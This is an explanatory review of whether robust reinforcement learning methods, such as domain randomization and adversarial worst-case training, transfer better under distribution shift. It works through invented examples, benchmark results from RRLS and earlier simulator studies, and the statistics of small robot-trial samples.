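# Do robust reinforcement learning methods transfer better under real distribution shift? The empirical evidence

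## What robust reinforcement learning assumes and how its transfer is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more numerical reward. Robust reinforcement learning deals with environments that change between training and use. Its methods train the program for a range of possible environments instead of a single one, in the hope that the learned behaviour will also work in environments not seen in training.

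Much of the motivation for robust reinforcement learning comes from robotics. Engineers often train a robot's controller in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, and then load it onto a machine whose motors, joints and floor differ from the simulated ones. Researchers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists it, along with noise and deliberate attacks, among the reasons controllers trained in idealized environments often fail catastrophically in real ones. Experiments on whether robust methods prevent such failures are easy to misread, because a method can pass every test on changes its designer anticipated and still fail on the changes it meets in deployment.

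### Policies, returns and simulators

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ (for a walking robot, its joint angles and velocities). The controller issues an action $a$, such as a set of motor torques, and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities, also called the transition kernel, describe all the physics, so a more slippery floor or a heavier torso changes $P$.

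A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Its return is the reward it accumulates over time. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use the expected discounted sum,

$$J(\pi; P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the expectation runs over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces under $P$. The second argument of $J$ is the one to watch. One and the same policy can have a different return under every $P$.

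Chi and colleagues describe an idealized simulator that takes any state and action and returns a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities. A robotics simulator such as MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, falls short of that ideal because it can only draw next states from the physics its designers wrote down. Zero-shot transfer means running a policy from such a simulator on a real system with no further learning.

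### Three objectives

The designer starts from a nominal model $P_0$, the single environment or simulator setting thought to describe reality best. A nominal method maximizes expected return only in that setting. Three general-purpose algorithms recur in this literature: PPO (proximal policy optimization), SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). They are nominal methods when trained on a single setting. Most robust methods extend an algorithm of this kind, called the base learner.

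Domain randomization trains the learner across a range of simulator settings instead of a single one. For each episode, the simulator draws parameters such as the friction coefficient and torso mass from a distribution $q$, and the learner maximizes its average return over the draws. Worst-case training instead uses an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the environments the method is meant to handle, and maximizes the return in whichever of them gives the lowest return.

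$$\text{Nominal:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi; P_0)$$

$$\text{Domain randomization:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim q}\big[J(\pi; P)\big]$$

$$\text{Worst-case:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\; J(\pi; P)$$

Many worst-case methods approximate the inner minimum with an adversary, a second network that learns to make the environment as hard as the set allows. In distributionally robust reinforcement learning, $\mathcal{U}$ contains every transition distribution within a stated statistical distance of the nominal one. Both approaches derive from the max-min formula, but domain randomization does not. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) points out that domain randomization never optimizes worst-case performance, although practitioners have used it convincingly. Most people would still call it robust, since it is meant to withstand a changed environment.

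An invented example shows how the three objectives can disagree. Suppose a robot has two gaits to choose from, with these made-up returns:

| | Normal friction | Low friction | Action delay (absent from training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Slow gait | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Nominal training uses only the first column and selects the fast gait, 10 against 7. Worst-case training over the two friction levels compares each gait's lower score, 2 against 6, and selects the slow one. Domain randomization can go either way. If the simulator draws the two friction levels with equal odds, the slow gait averages 6.5 and the fast one 6. At 80/20 odds in favour of normal friction, the fast gait averages 8.4 and the slow one 6.8. The choice flips where normal friction makes up four sevenths of the draws, about 57%. So the result rests on a distribution that somebody had to pick, perhaps with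 little evidence. (Worst-case training needs no odds. It does need an edge to the uncertainty set, and somebody has to pick that too.)

Some methods compromise between averaging and the strict minimum. EPOpt, one of the algorithms compared in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018), maximizes the average return over only the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sampled environments. At $\varepsilon = 1$ this is plain domain randomization, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks it approaches worst-case training. With the invented numbers at 80/20 odds, the fast gait scores higher when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.47, and the slow gait scores higher below that. Packer and colleagues also note that a robust policy may give up performance on many variants of the environment to avoid failing on a few.

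Now suppose the robot goes into service and its commands reach the motors late, which never happened in training. Suppose also that the slow gait spends longer on one leg and depends more on timely corrections, so it returns 4 under the delay while the fast gait returns 5. The slow gait still returns at least 6 in every environment inside $\mathcal{U}$, but the delay lies outside that set. Enlarging the set to include the delay would not have reversed the outcome. The minimum returns would become 2 for the fast gait and 4 for the slow gait, so worst-case training would still select the slow gait, and its guarantee would drop from 6 to 4. When robust training works, it guarantees a minimum return across $\mathcal{U}$, but the robust policy will not necessarily score higher than the alternative in the environment where it is deployed.

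The inner minimum also requires an assumption about how often the environment may change. In what Zouitine and colleagues call the static model, one set of transition probabilities holds for the whole run. In the dynamic model, an adversary picks new ones at every step, after observing the state and the action. In theory, the two models agree for "rectangular" uncertainty sets, in which the choice at one state and action doesn't limit the choice at another. Chi and colleagues adopt that condition to keep the problem tractable. Physical parameters violate it because, for example, a torso has the same mass in every posture. An algorithm that assumes rectangularity may therefore optimize for a body whose mass changes from step to step, and Zouitine and colleagues warn that the policy it finds might differ from the one that solves the original max-min problem.

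### Inside the range, shifts in size, shifts in kind

The mildest test of transfer stays within the range of parameters used in training. Packer and colleagues built their benchmark to separate this case from harder ones. Each of its six environments has a deterministic version, with every parameter at its default; a random version, which draws the parameters from a box around the defaults; and an extreme version, which draws them from intervals on either side of that box. A policy trained on the random version has to interpolate when tested on that version and extrapolate when tested on the extreme one. Packer and colleagues intended the extreme version to represent the unusual cases that a system must handle in deployment without having seen them.

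This sort of extrapolation is a shift in size, meaning that the test sets a quantity outside the range over which training varied it. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes several such shifts for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Contact friction was between 0.2 and 1.1 in training and 0.1 in the test. Link masses ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times their normal value in training and reached 1.5 times in the test. Commands arrived one to three control steps (20 to 60 milliseconds) late in training and four steps late in the test.

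A shift in kind changes something that training did not vary at all, such as a delay when training varied only masses. Chen and colleagues sort possible shifts by where they enter the loop between policy and environment: the physics, the observations, the commands that reach the motors, the rewards, the timing, and the appearance or meaning of the scene. They note that robustness to one does not necessarily extend to the others or to combinations. Gu and colleagues similarly blame the weakness of existing robust policies partly on designs that address a single type of disruption.

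Whether a test counts as a shift in size or in kind depends on what the policy trained on, so the same test can be a shift in size for one method and a shift in kind for another. In the G1 study, plain PPO trained only on the nominal setting, while domain randomization and two other methods trained with delays of up to 60 milliseconds. The 80-millisecond test delay was slightly longer than those three methods had trained with, but it was an entirely new kind of disturbance for plain PPO. If the three methods do better on such a test, it is probably because training with delays also helps with slightly longer ones. The result gives almost no information about how the methods would handle a disturbance that none of them had trained on.

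(The boundary can blur. A policy that trained under random pushes has never carried a heavier torso, yet a steady downward push loads the legs much as extra weight does. By the definition that is still a shift in kind, just a gentle one.)

### Why a simulated change is only a stand-in

A held-out perturbation is a change to the environment that appears in testing but not in training. Most are simulated because simulation is cheaper. The experimenter changes one of the simulator's parameters and leaves everything else the same. In a real deployment, the possible changes are not listed in advance, and many may occur together, such as worn gears, a half-empty battery, a loose cable and a carpet. Simulated tests also cannot detect an error that the simulator makes in both training and testing. If its model of foot contact is wrong, a policy trained with that model can still pass a test that uses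 it.

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a real shift of a kind that no benchmark includes. One of their policies for folding a shirt with two robot arms succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the laboratory was reorganized, it failed in all 8 runs from the same starting positions. They suspected a distribution shift but did not identify its cause. The policy had learned from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, so the case is not evidence for or against robust training, but it does show that a change nobody thought to record can have a large effect.

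Simulated tests are useful when their results correlate with real ones. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, call evaluation on hardware the gold standard and simulation an imperfect proxy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one technique that pairs simulated with real trials reduces the number of hardware trials needed by up to a quarter when the two sets of results correlate strongly, but not at all when the correlation is near zero. Experimenters can also measure where a real robot falls on a simulated severity scale. Chen and colleagues did this for a two-armed robot, using its logs to place its execution delay (83 milliseconds) and the noise in its commands (0.020 radians) at the second of four levels. This method can calibrate only the disturbances that someone has already identified.

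### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of robust methods keeps the base learner fixed. If a robust method built on SAC beats plain PPO on a slippery floor, the gain may come from the robust part or from SAC. Chen and colleagues say the gains in their own main comparison reflect both the robust methods and the strength of the base learner. Zouitine and colleagues kept the base learner fixed by building every method in their study on TD3 with the same network architecture.

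Access to varied simulators matters just as much. Some robust algorithms sample only from the nominal model, while others can sample from the whole uncertainty set. Zouitine and colleagues report that the nominal-only algorithms perform worse because they cannot use experience from other models. By the same logic, a policy trained on a hundred simulated floors has an advantage over one trained on a single floor, whatever objective either maximized. The informative comparison for worst-case training is therefore domain randomization over the same range. If worst-case training does better, the gain can be attributed to the minimum in its objective, but if it beats only the nominal learner, variety alone may explain the gain. The G1 comparison in *RobustRLlib* mixes policies that had randomized training with policies that did not, as Chen and colleagues disclose.

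Training budgets can also differ, because an adversary needs extra steps to learn. Chen and colleagues trained PPO for about 2 million environment steps and ATLA, a method built on PPO in which an adversary perturbs the observations, for about 5 million. They followed the ratio used in the original ATLA study, but the budgets were still unequal. Even matching the step counts would not necessarily equalize the budgets, because algorithms differ in time per step. On a simulated two-legged walker, PPO completed 2 million steps in 0.8 hours, while SAC took 1.6 hours for 1 million.

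Two training runs of the same algorithm that differ only in their random seed, the number that initializes the random draws, can also produce policies of quite different quality, so a comparison needs several seeds for each method. Chen and colleagues used five in their main study and three on the humanoid. Zouitine and colleagues used ten, and in many environments the results still varied too much to support a statistical conclusion.

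A comparison also needs both worst-case and average scores. In the gait example at 80/20 odds, the slow gait is ahead by 4 points in the worst case and behind by 1.6 on average, so an experimenter who reports only one score can make either gait look clearly better. Zouitine and colleagues test each policy on an evenly spaced grid of parameter values and report both the lowest score and the mean. Sampling noise aside, the lowest score on a grid is an optimistic estimate of the true worst case, because the worst setting may lie between two grid points.

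### How little a few robot trials can show

Hardware tests include physical effects that the simulator misses, but Snyder and colleagues note that practical constraints often limit evaluations of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials. They add that researchers frequently don't report whether the comparison is statistically valid.

Take a policy that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies to exactly this sample size. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its endpoints are

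$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, the numerator is $0.992 \pm 0.314$ and the denominator is 1.384, which gives an interval from 0.49 to 0.94. The policy might succeed about half the time or nearly always. A rival that succeeds in 5 of 10 trials has an interval from 0.24 to 0.76. The two intervals overlap widely, and Fisher's exact test, which compares the counts directly, gives a p-value of 0.35. Two equally good policies could therefore easily differ by three successes in ten trials each.

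Estimates of a success rate become more precise only slowly as trials are added. According to *RoboLab* (2026), the margin around a success rate near 50% is about 30 percentage points either way with 10 trials and still about 10 points with 100. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that telling a true success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 with conventional error rates takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Even 20 successes in 20 trials leave a lower bound of 83.2% on the true success rate. Small samples can still reveal large effects. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002 for the shirt-folding policy's fall from 13 successes in 20 trials to 0 in 8. But if a robust method raised success on a real robot from 60% to 70%, which would be a useful gain, most laboratories could not run enough trials to detect it reliably.

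The interval also assumes independent trials, but *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may be correlated through a shared setup, a shared operator or one continuous session. The interval describes only one trained policy on one robot. Another seed of the same method, or a second robot of the same model, could behave differently, and repeating trials on the first robot would not show this.

Experimenters can learn more from the same number of trials. Snyder and colleagues recommend scoring partial progress, because a yes-or-no scale counts a policy that completes 90% of a task as a failure, just like one that never moves. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which establishing a performance gap took 18 trials with graded scores and 80 with yes-or-no scores. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise matching the starting conditions, alternating the policies within a single session,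 and keeping the evaluator from knowing which one is running.

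## RRLS: changes of mass and friction inside the training range

Robust training should help most when the test varies the same quantities as training, over the same range. RRLS, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite that Zouitine and colleagues released in 2024, tests this case in simulation. Its main comparison covers five methods that use TD3 as the base learner: nominal TD3, domain randomization, and three methods with a learned adversary (RARL, NR-MDP and M2TD3). If worst-case training gains nothing over domain randomization here, its supporters need a separate reason to expect a gain on a real robot, where the changes are less likely to match those in training.

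### What each adversary controls

In the original 2017 version of RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), an adversary pushes on the robot's body at every time step. For a one-legged hopper, it applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. The controller and the adversary take turns training, starting with the controller, and each is frozen while the other trains. The adversary earns reward whenever the controller loses it.

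The turn-taking can go badly wrong. Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), show this with a small game. One player picks $x$ to maximize, and the other picks $y$ to minimize,

$$f(x,y) = y^2 - x^2 + c\,xy.$$

The game has a stable solution at $x = y = 0$. But if each player fully optimizes against the other's last choice, the updates are $x \leftarrow (c/2)\,y$ and $y \leftarrow -(c/2)\,x$, which diverge whenever $c$ exceeds 2. With $c = 4$ and a start at $y = 1$, the successive choices are $x = 2$, $y = -4$, $x = -8$, $y = 16$. If the players instead take small simultaneous gradient steps with a step size of 0.1, each step brings the pair about 11% closer to the solution.

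Stopping each turn early reduces the problem, but Tanabe and colleagues point to a second one. RARL's controller learns from a critic, a network that estimates the expected return from a given state and action. The critic does not receive the disturbance as an input, so when the adversary changes its behaviour, the same state and action lead to different returns, and nothing in the critic's inputs explains the difference.

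NR-MDP (noisy action robust Markov decision process) gives the adversary part of the steering wheel. Controller and adversary each propose an action, and the simulator executes a weighted mixture,

$$a_{\text{applied}} = \alpha\, a + (1-\alpha)\,\bar a,$$

where $a$ is the controller's action and $\bar a$ the adversary's. If, say, $\alpha = 0.9$, the controller asks for a torque of 1 and the adversary for $-1$, the motor receives 0.8. The adversary never touches the masses or the friction, so the body and the floor stay nominal throughout training.

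Tanabe and colleagues introduced M2TD3 (max-min TD3), in which an adversary directly chooses the simulator's physical parameters. The vector $\omega$ holds these parameters, for example a friction coefficient and two masses. Training repeats the following steps.

1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws one $\omega$ and keeps it until the episode ends. It stores every transition together with that $\omega$.
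2. The critic $Q(s,a,\omega)$ takes the parameters as an extra input. It learns to predict $r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'), \omega)$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows under the same parameters.
3. The algorithm maintains five candidates for the worst parameters, $\hat\omega_1, \dots, \hat\omega_5$. It asks the critic which of them gives the lowest value, moves the policy uphill in value under that candidate, and moves the candidate itself downhill.
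4. It replaces a candidate with a random draw if the candidate has come too close to another or has rarely been the worst.
5. The draws for new episodes cover the whole range at first and later concentrate around the candidates.

Several candidates are needed because the value may have several low points, and an adversary stuck in one would leave the policy undefended everywhere else. On a pole-balancing task, Tanabe and colleagues measured a worst-case return of 822 with five candidates and 577 with one.

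### Five tasks on a grid of a thousand settings

Zouitine and colleagues used five MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated bodies run, hop, walk or stand up, and varied three parameters in each. In the Walker task, a two-legged figure walks forward while the tester sets these quantities:

| Parameter | Nominal value | Range in training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.7 | 0.1 to 4.0 |
| Torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 5.0 |
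| Thigh mass | 3.93 | 0.1 to 6.0 |

RRLS trains each method for five million steps with ten random seeds. For testing, it divides each parameter's range into ten equal segments, which yields 1,000 combinations per task. The parameters stay fixed while the policy runs. The policy's worst-case score is its lowest return over these combinations, and its average-case score is its mean return.

These ranges go far beyond what a factory tolerance or a worn part would produce. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the nominal mass of the front left leg is 0.04 and the range extends to 3.0, which is 75 times as heavy. Because the grid is evenly spaced, its second-lowest leg mass is already at least seven times the nominal one. For Hopper, torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0 but the nominal value is 3.53, so the test never includes the environment in which nominal TD3 was trained. This puts TD3 at a disadvantage,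 and a robust method would have to perform poorly to lose to it.

The uniform grid also matches the objective of domain randomization, which trains on uniform draws from the same parameter ranges. Domain randomization's average-case score is therefore close to a measure of how well its training went, and the same is true of M2TD3's worst-case score. Neither method is tested on larger changes than it trained on, or on different kinds of change.

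### The scores and their spreads

Returns differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so Zouitine and colleagues rescale each score $v$ before averaging over the five tasks:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}\right|}.$$

On Walker, the worst-case returns were 114 for TD3, 2,214 for M2TD3 and 1,318 for domain randomization. Domain randomization therefore scores $(1318 - 114)/(2214 - 114) = 0.57$, or 57% of M2TD3's gain over TD3. TD3 scores 0 by definition, and M2TD3 scores 1 on every task where it beats TD3. The averages over the five tasks, with spreads across seeds, were as follows.

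| Method | Varied in training | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 0.0 ± 0.60 | 0.0 ± 0.68 |
| Domain randomization | Masses and friction, at random | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| M2TD3 | Masses and friction, by adversary | 1.0 ± 1.01 | 1.0 ± 0.59 |
| RARL | Probably masses and friction, by adversary | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| NR-MDP | Actions, by adversary | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

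M2TD3 is best in the worst case and domain randomization is best on average, so each wins on the objective it optimizes, but the spreads make this result less clear. The 1.01 beside M2TD3's worst-case score is the mean of five task-level standard deviations, one of which, for HumanoidStandup, is 3.32. On that task, M2TD3's worst-case return exceeded TD3's by only about 7,300 points, while the standard deviation between M2TD3's seeds was about 24,300. Dividing by such a small, noisy difference inflates every other number on the task. Without HumanoidStandup, NR-MDP's score would be about −0.18 instead of −0.58.

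The raw returns are a better guide. If the spreads are standard deviations over ten seeds, the standard error of a difference between two methods follows directly. M2TD3's worst-case return beats TD3's by more than four standard errors on four tasks, all except HumanoidStandup. Guarding against these changes clearly helps compared with ignoring them. The comparison with domain randomization is much weaker:

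| Task | M2TD3, worst case | Domain randomization, worst case | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,323 ± 649 | 20 ± 395 | 9.6 |
| Walker | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 1,318 ± 778 | 1.8 |
| HumanoidStandup | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 0.6 |
| Hopper | 274 ± 132 | 245 ± 167 | 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,032 ± 410 | 2,211 ± 916 | −0.6 |

Even inside the training range, worst-case training achieved a clearly higher worst-case return than domain randomization on only one of the five tasks, Ant. The difference on Walker was in the same direction but less clear. On average-case returns, domain randomization was ahead by more than four standard errors on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and roughly level on the other two tasks.

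Ant is also the task on which the published numbers agree least. Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on the same three Ant parameters, also with five million training steps, and reported a worst-case return of about 100, while RRLS reported 2,323. For HalfCheetah, they reported 930 and RRLS reported 2,032. The RRLS runs used Tanabe and colleagues' official code. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the gap, since RRLS averaged fewer episodes at each grid point (5 instead of 30), and noisier averages tend to lower the minimum. Whatever the cause, an absolute worst-case return measured in one implementation of a task may not carry over to another, even when both simulate the same robot.

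RARL does worse than its age alone would suggest. In the worst case, domain randomization beats it on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, while RARL is ahead on Ant and HumanoidStandup. (The text of the RRLS paper reverses these two groups, but its normalized and raw scores both support the grouping given here.) RARL's average-case returns are lower than even nominal TD3's on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. On HalfCheetah it averages 207, against 2,351 for TD3, which means the robot hardly runs at all.

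The width of the range matters too. Tanabe and colleagues added two tasks in which a single parameter varied over a narrower range. Domain randomization had a better worst case than max-min training in both, scoring 6,760 against 5,270 on HalfCheetah and 3,420 against 2,880 on Hopper. They suggest that when performance varies little across the range, maximizing the average already yields a good minimum, while the harder max-min optimization produces a worse policy. This is a concern for worst-case training, because the uncertainty about a carefully measured robot is closer to these narrow ranges than to one that includes an ant with a leg 75 times too heavy.

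### Trained on actions, tested on masses

NR-MDP may have come last because it trained against disturbed actions but was tested on changed masses and friction, a different kind of shift. In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues also ran each NR-MDP policy against the adversary it had trained with, and the results support this explanation.

| Task | NR-MDP against its own adversary | NR-MDP, grid average | TD3, grid average |
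|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | 2,351 |
| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 733 |
| Walker | 5,170 | 1,501 | 2,965 |
| Ant | 5,580 | 4,198 | 2,600 |

These policies trained successfully. The HalfCheetah policy returned almost 11,000 while an opponent interfered with its motors, and about an eighth of that over the grid. Part of the drop is due to the severity of the grid, which also hurts TD3. But on three of the four tasks, the adversarially trained policy did worse than TD3, which had no robust training, so learning to withstand disturbed actions had not made it robust to changes in mass and friction.

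A plausible reason is that an adversary acting through the motors can weaken or misdirect a torque, but it cannot make the floor slippery or add weight to a limb. A policy can cope with disturbed torques by reacting quickly and keeping some torque in reserve, but a very heavy thigh may require a different gait. The exception is Ant, where NR-MDP's average is clearly better than TD3's, perhaps because a four-legged robot can move cautiously without losing much performance. Training on a different kind of disturbance from the one tested can still help, but it didn't do so reliably.

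The reason for RARL's poor results is less certain, because the RRLS appendices do not state what its adversary controlled in training. The code offers the force ranges of the original method (up to 3 units either way on the ant's torso and front legs) as a separate uncertainty set. If the adversary applied those forces, RARL was in the same position as NR-MDP. More likely, the adversary set masses and friction, since the main experiment uses the three-parameter ranges. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) also reports the same RARL scores and describes its modified version of RARL as one that limits the search for worst-case parameters. If so, RARL did badly even though it trained on the right quantities, and something else must explain its results.

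### Parameters that change at every step

One suspect is the speed of the adversary. The RRLS test follows the static model, but a step-by-step adversary can make the torso heavy while the robot pushes off and light while it lands. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\min_{\omega_0,\omega_1,\dots} J(\pi;\omega_0,\omega_1,\dots) \;\le\; \min_{\omega} J(\pi;\omega,\omega,\dots),$$

because a constant sequence is one of the sequences that the moving adversary may choose. The left side can be far below the right, and a policy that maximizes it may give up speed to guard against changes that the test never makes.

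Tanabe and colleagues tested fairly directly how much performance is lost by assuming the worst parameters afresh at every step. They compared M3DDPG, which does this, with a version of their own method that uses the same base learner (DDPG, the predecessor of TD3) but fixes the parameters within an episode. The fixed version had the better worst-case score on 17 of 19 tasks. On Walker with three parameters, it scored 820 and M3DDPG scored 280. On HalfCheetah, it scored 1,200 and M3DDPG scored −660, which means that M3DDPG's cheetah ran backwards or did not run.

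Zouitine and colleagues class M2TD3 among the methods that solve the step-by-step problem, but that doesn't match Tanabe and colleagues' description of the algorithm. M2TD3 changes the parameters only between episodes, and its five candidates are plain vectors that don't depend on the robot's state. M2TD3, the strongest adversarial method in RRLS, is therefore the one whose adversary most resembles the test.

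*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* tries a middle course by letting the parameters move, but only slowly:

$$\|\omega_{t+1} - \omega_t\| \le L.$$

With every range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the study trains with $L = 0.001$. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an adversary at full speed needs all of it to carry one parameter from end to end. This resembles wear or changing traffic more than a mass that flickers. On the same fixed grid, with the same normalization, the slower adversaries gave these results:

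| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Time-constrained RARL | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |

RARL improves greatly on both measures, which suggests that the adversary's speed caused much of the trouble. Time-constrained RARL also has average-case scores close to those of domain randomization on every task, which makes some sense because an adversary that can barely move leaves the learner with nearly fixed parameters for the episode, much as random draws do.

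The result for M2TD3 looks better still, with nearly three times the original's average-case gain and no loss in the worst case, but it is harder to interpret. Zouitine and colleagues removed the multiple candidates and the rule for replacing them, and added an adversary network that reacts to the state. The original already held its parameters fixed within an episode, so the new version's adversary is faster than the original's. Some other change in the redesign must therefore account for at least part of the gain.

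The unchanged worst-case average also hides a gain on one task and a loss on another. The time-constrained version raised the worst-case return on HalfCheetah from 2,032 to 3,287 but lowered it on Ant from 2,323 to −271, which removed M2TD3's one clear advantage over domain randomization. Giving the policy the true masses and friction as inputs did not fix this. That variant had the best average-case score of all, 3.12, but a worst-case score of only 0.39.

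The study also tests every policy against a newly trained slow adversary, and here domain randomization beats M2TD3, 1.47 to 1.0. But this "worst case" is mild. On Ant, domain randomization returns 7,501 on average over the grid, 7,247 against the slow adversary and 20 at its worst grid point. An adversary that can change the parameters only slowly seems to leave most episodes far from the hardest values, so the test behaves more like an average over the range than a search for its minimum.

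*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) replaces the moving adversary with a series of fixed environments. Its algorithm, IWOCS, trains an ordinary policy in one environment, searches the whole range for the setting where the current controller does worst, trains another policy there, and repeats. At run time it follows whichever of these policies has the lowest return predicted by its critic. In states that none of the critics were well trained on, it uses a policy trained with domain randomization. Over eleven versions of the MuJoCo tasks, its worst-case score averaged 1.88, against 1.0 for M2TD3 and 0.70 for domain randomization. Its average-case score was also the highest, at 3.01.

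Those margins can't be credited to the fixed environments alone, because the base learners differ. IWOCS uses SAC, its rivals use TD3 or DDPG, and the comparison includes no plain SAC policy. Zouitine and colleagues took the rivals' scores from the earlier study by Tanabe and colleagues. The averages also depend heavily on Hopper, where IWOCS scored 6.34 with two varied parameters and 4.64 with three. On Ant with three parameters it scored 0.43, and its designers suspect that an ant with almost no mass and almost no friction moves too chaotically for the learner to collect useful experience.

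## Early simulator tests against nominal learners

Between 2018 and 2022, four simulator studies compared robust methods with ordinary learners, mostly under conditions the robust methods had not trained on. Ordinary training did better in two of the studies, and worst-case training did better in the other two. Much of the disagreement comes from what the ordinary learner trained on in each study and whether the robust method learned the task at all.

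### Keeping only the worst episodes

Packer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that ordinary algorithms generalize better than algorithms designed for generalization. They used PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic) as the ordinary algorithms and combined each with EPOpt and with RL², an adaptive method. *EPOpt* (2016) originally used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, as the base learner.

In each round of EPOpt, the policy plays 100 episodes, each with freshly drawn parameters. The algorithm then updates the policy using only the fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes with the lowest reward. Packer and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1 for the first 100 rounds and to 0.1 afterwards. Training lasted 15,000 episodes, so the first 10,000 amounted to plain domain randomization, and the policy learned from only 500 of the last 5,000. The selection is also noisy, because an episode in an easy environment can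 score badly if the policy happens to try a poor action.

RL² is designed to identify the current environment rather than to be robust to all environments. Its network retains its memory across two episodes with the same environment parameters, so early observations can guide later actions.

Each score is the percentage of episodes in which the policy reaches a goal, such as walking 20 metres. "Default" means training and testing on the default parameters, and "interpolation" means training and testing on the random version of the environment. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: default-trained policies tested on the random version, default-trained policies tested on the extreme version, and policies trained on the random version and tested on the extreme version. The averages over six environments, with standard deviations over five runs, were as follows.

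| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 ± 6.1 | 76.6 ± 1.5 | 63.7 ± 2.1 |
| PPO | 78.2 ± 1.5 | 70.6 ± 6.7 | 48.4 ± 3.2 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 ± 2.9 | 7.7 ± 0.6 | 2.4 ± 1.6 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 ± 8.1 | 85.2 ± 6.6 | 59.3 ± 5.8 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 ± 6.7 | 46.3 ± 4.7 | 33.5 ± 4.6 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 ± 4.5 | 29.9 ± 9.0 | 21.4 ± 4.4 |

EPOpt with PPO has the best default and interpolation scores here, which fits poorly with the general conclusion against specialized methods. That conclusion depends on the other three combinations, which often failed to learn even the default environments. Plain A2C updates its policy every 5 to 15 steps, while EPOpt updates only after 100 whole episodes, so EPOpt with A2C probably had far too few updates.

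On the other hand, EPOpt's advantage over plain PPO is less solid than the averages suggest:

| Environment | PPO, interpolation | EPOpt with PPO, interpolation | PPO, extrapolation | EPOpt with PPO, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 72.8 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| MountainCar | 84.1 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Pendulum | 31.8 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
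| HalfCheetah | 95.0 | 99.3 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Hopper | 39.7 | 80.8 | 10.4 | 21.4 |

On Pendulum, plain PPO never learned to balance even the default pendulum, although A2C with the same network architecture always did. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so this one failure reduced PPO's extrapolation score for the task to zero. Without Pendulum, EPOpt's average lead shrinks from 14.6 to 8.4 points in interpolation and from 10.9 to 2.1 in extrapolation. Nearly all of the remaining interpolation lead comes from Hopper, where the difference is about 2.7 standard errors.

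The interpolation scores are more informative about robust training. In that test, ordinary PPO and A2C also trained on randomly drawn parameters, which is domain randomization, and with that variety alone they reached success rates of 71% and 77%. The extrapolation scores are harder to use because two of their three components come from policies trained in a single environment. In that setting EPOpt has no hard environments to select, so the "worst" episodes it keeps are only the unlucky ones.

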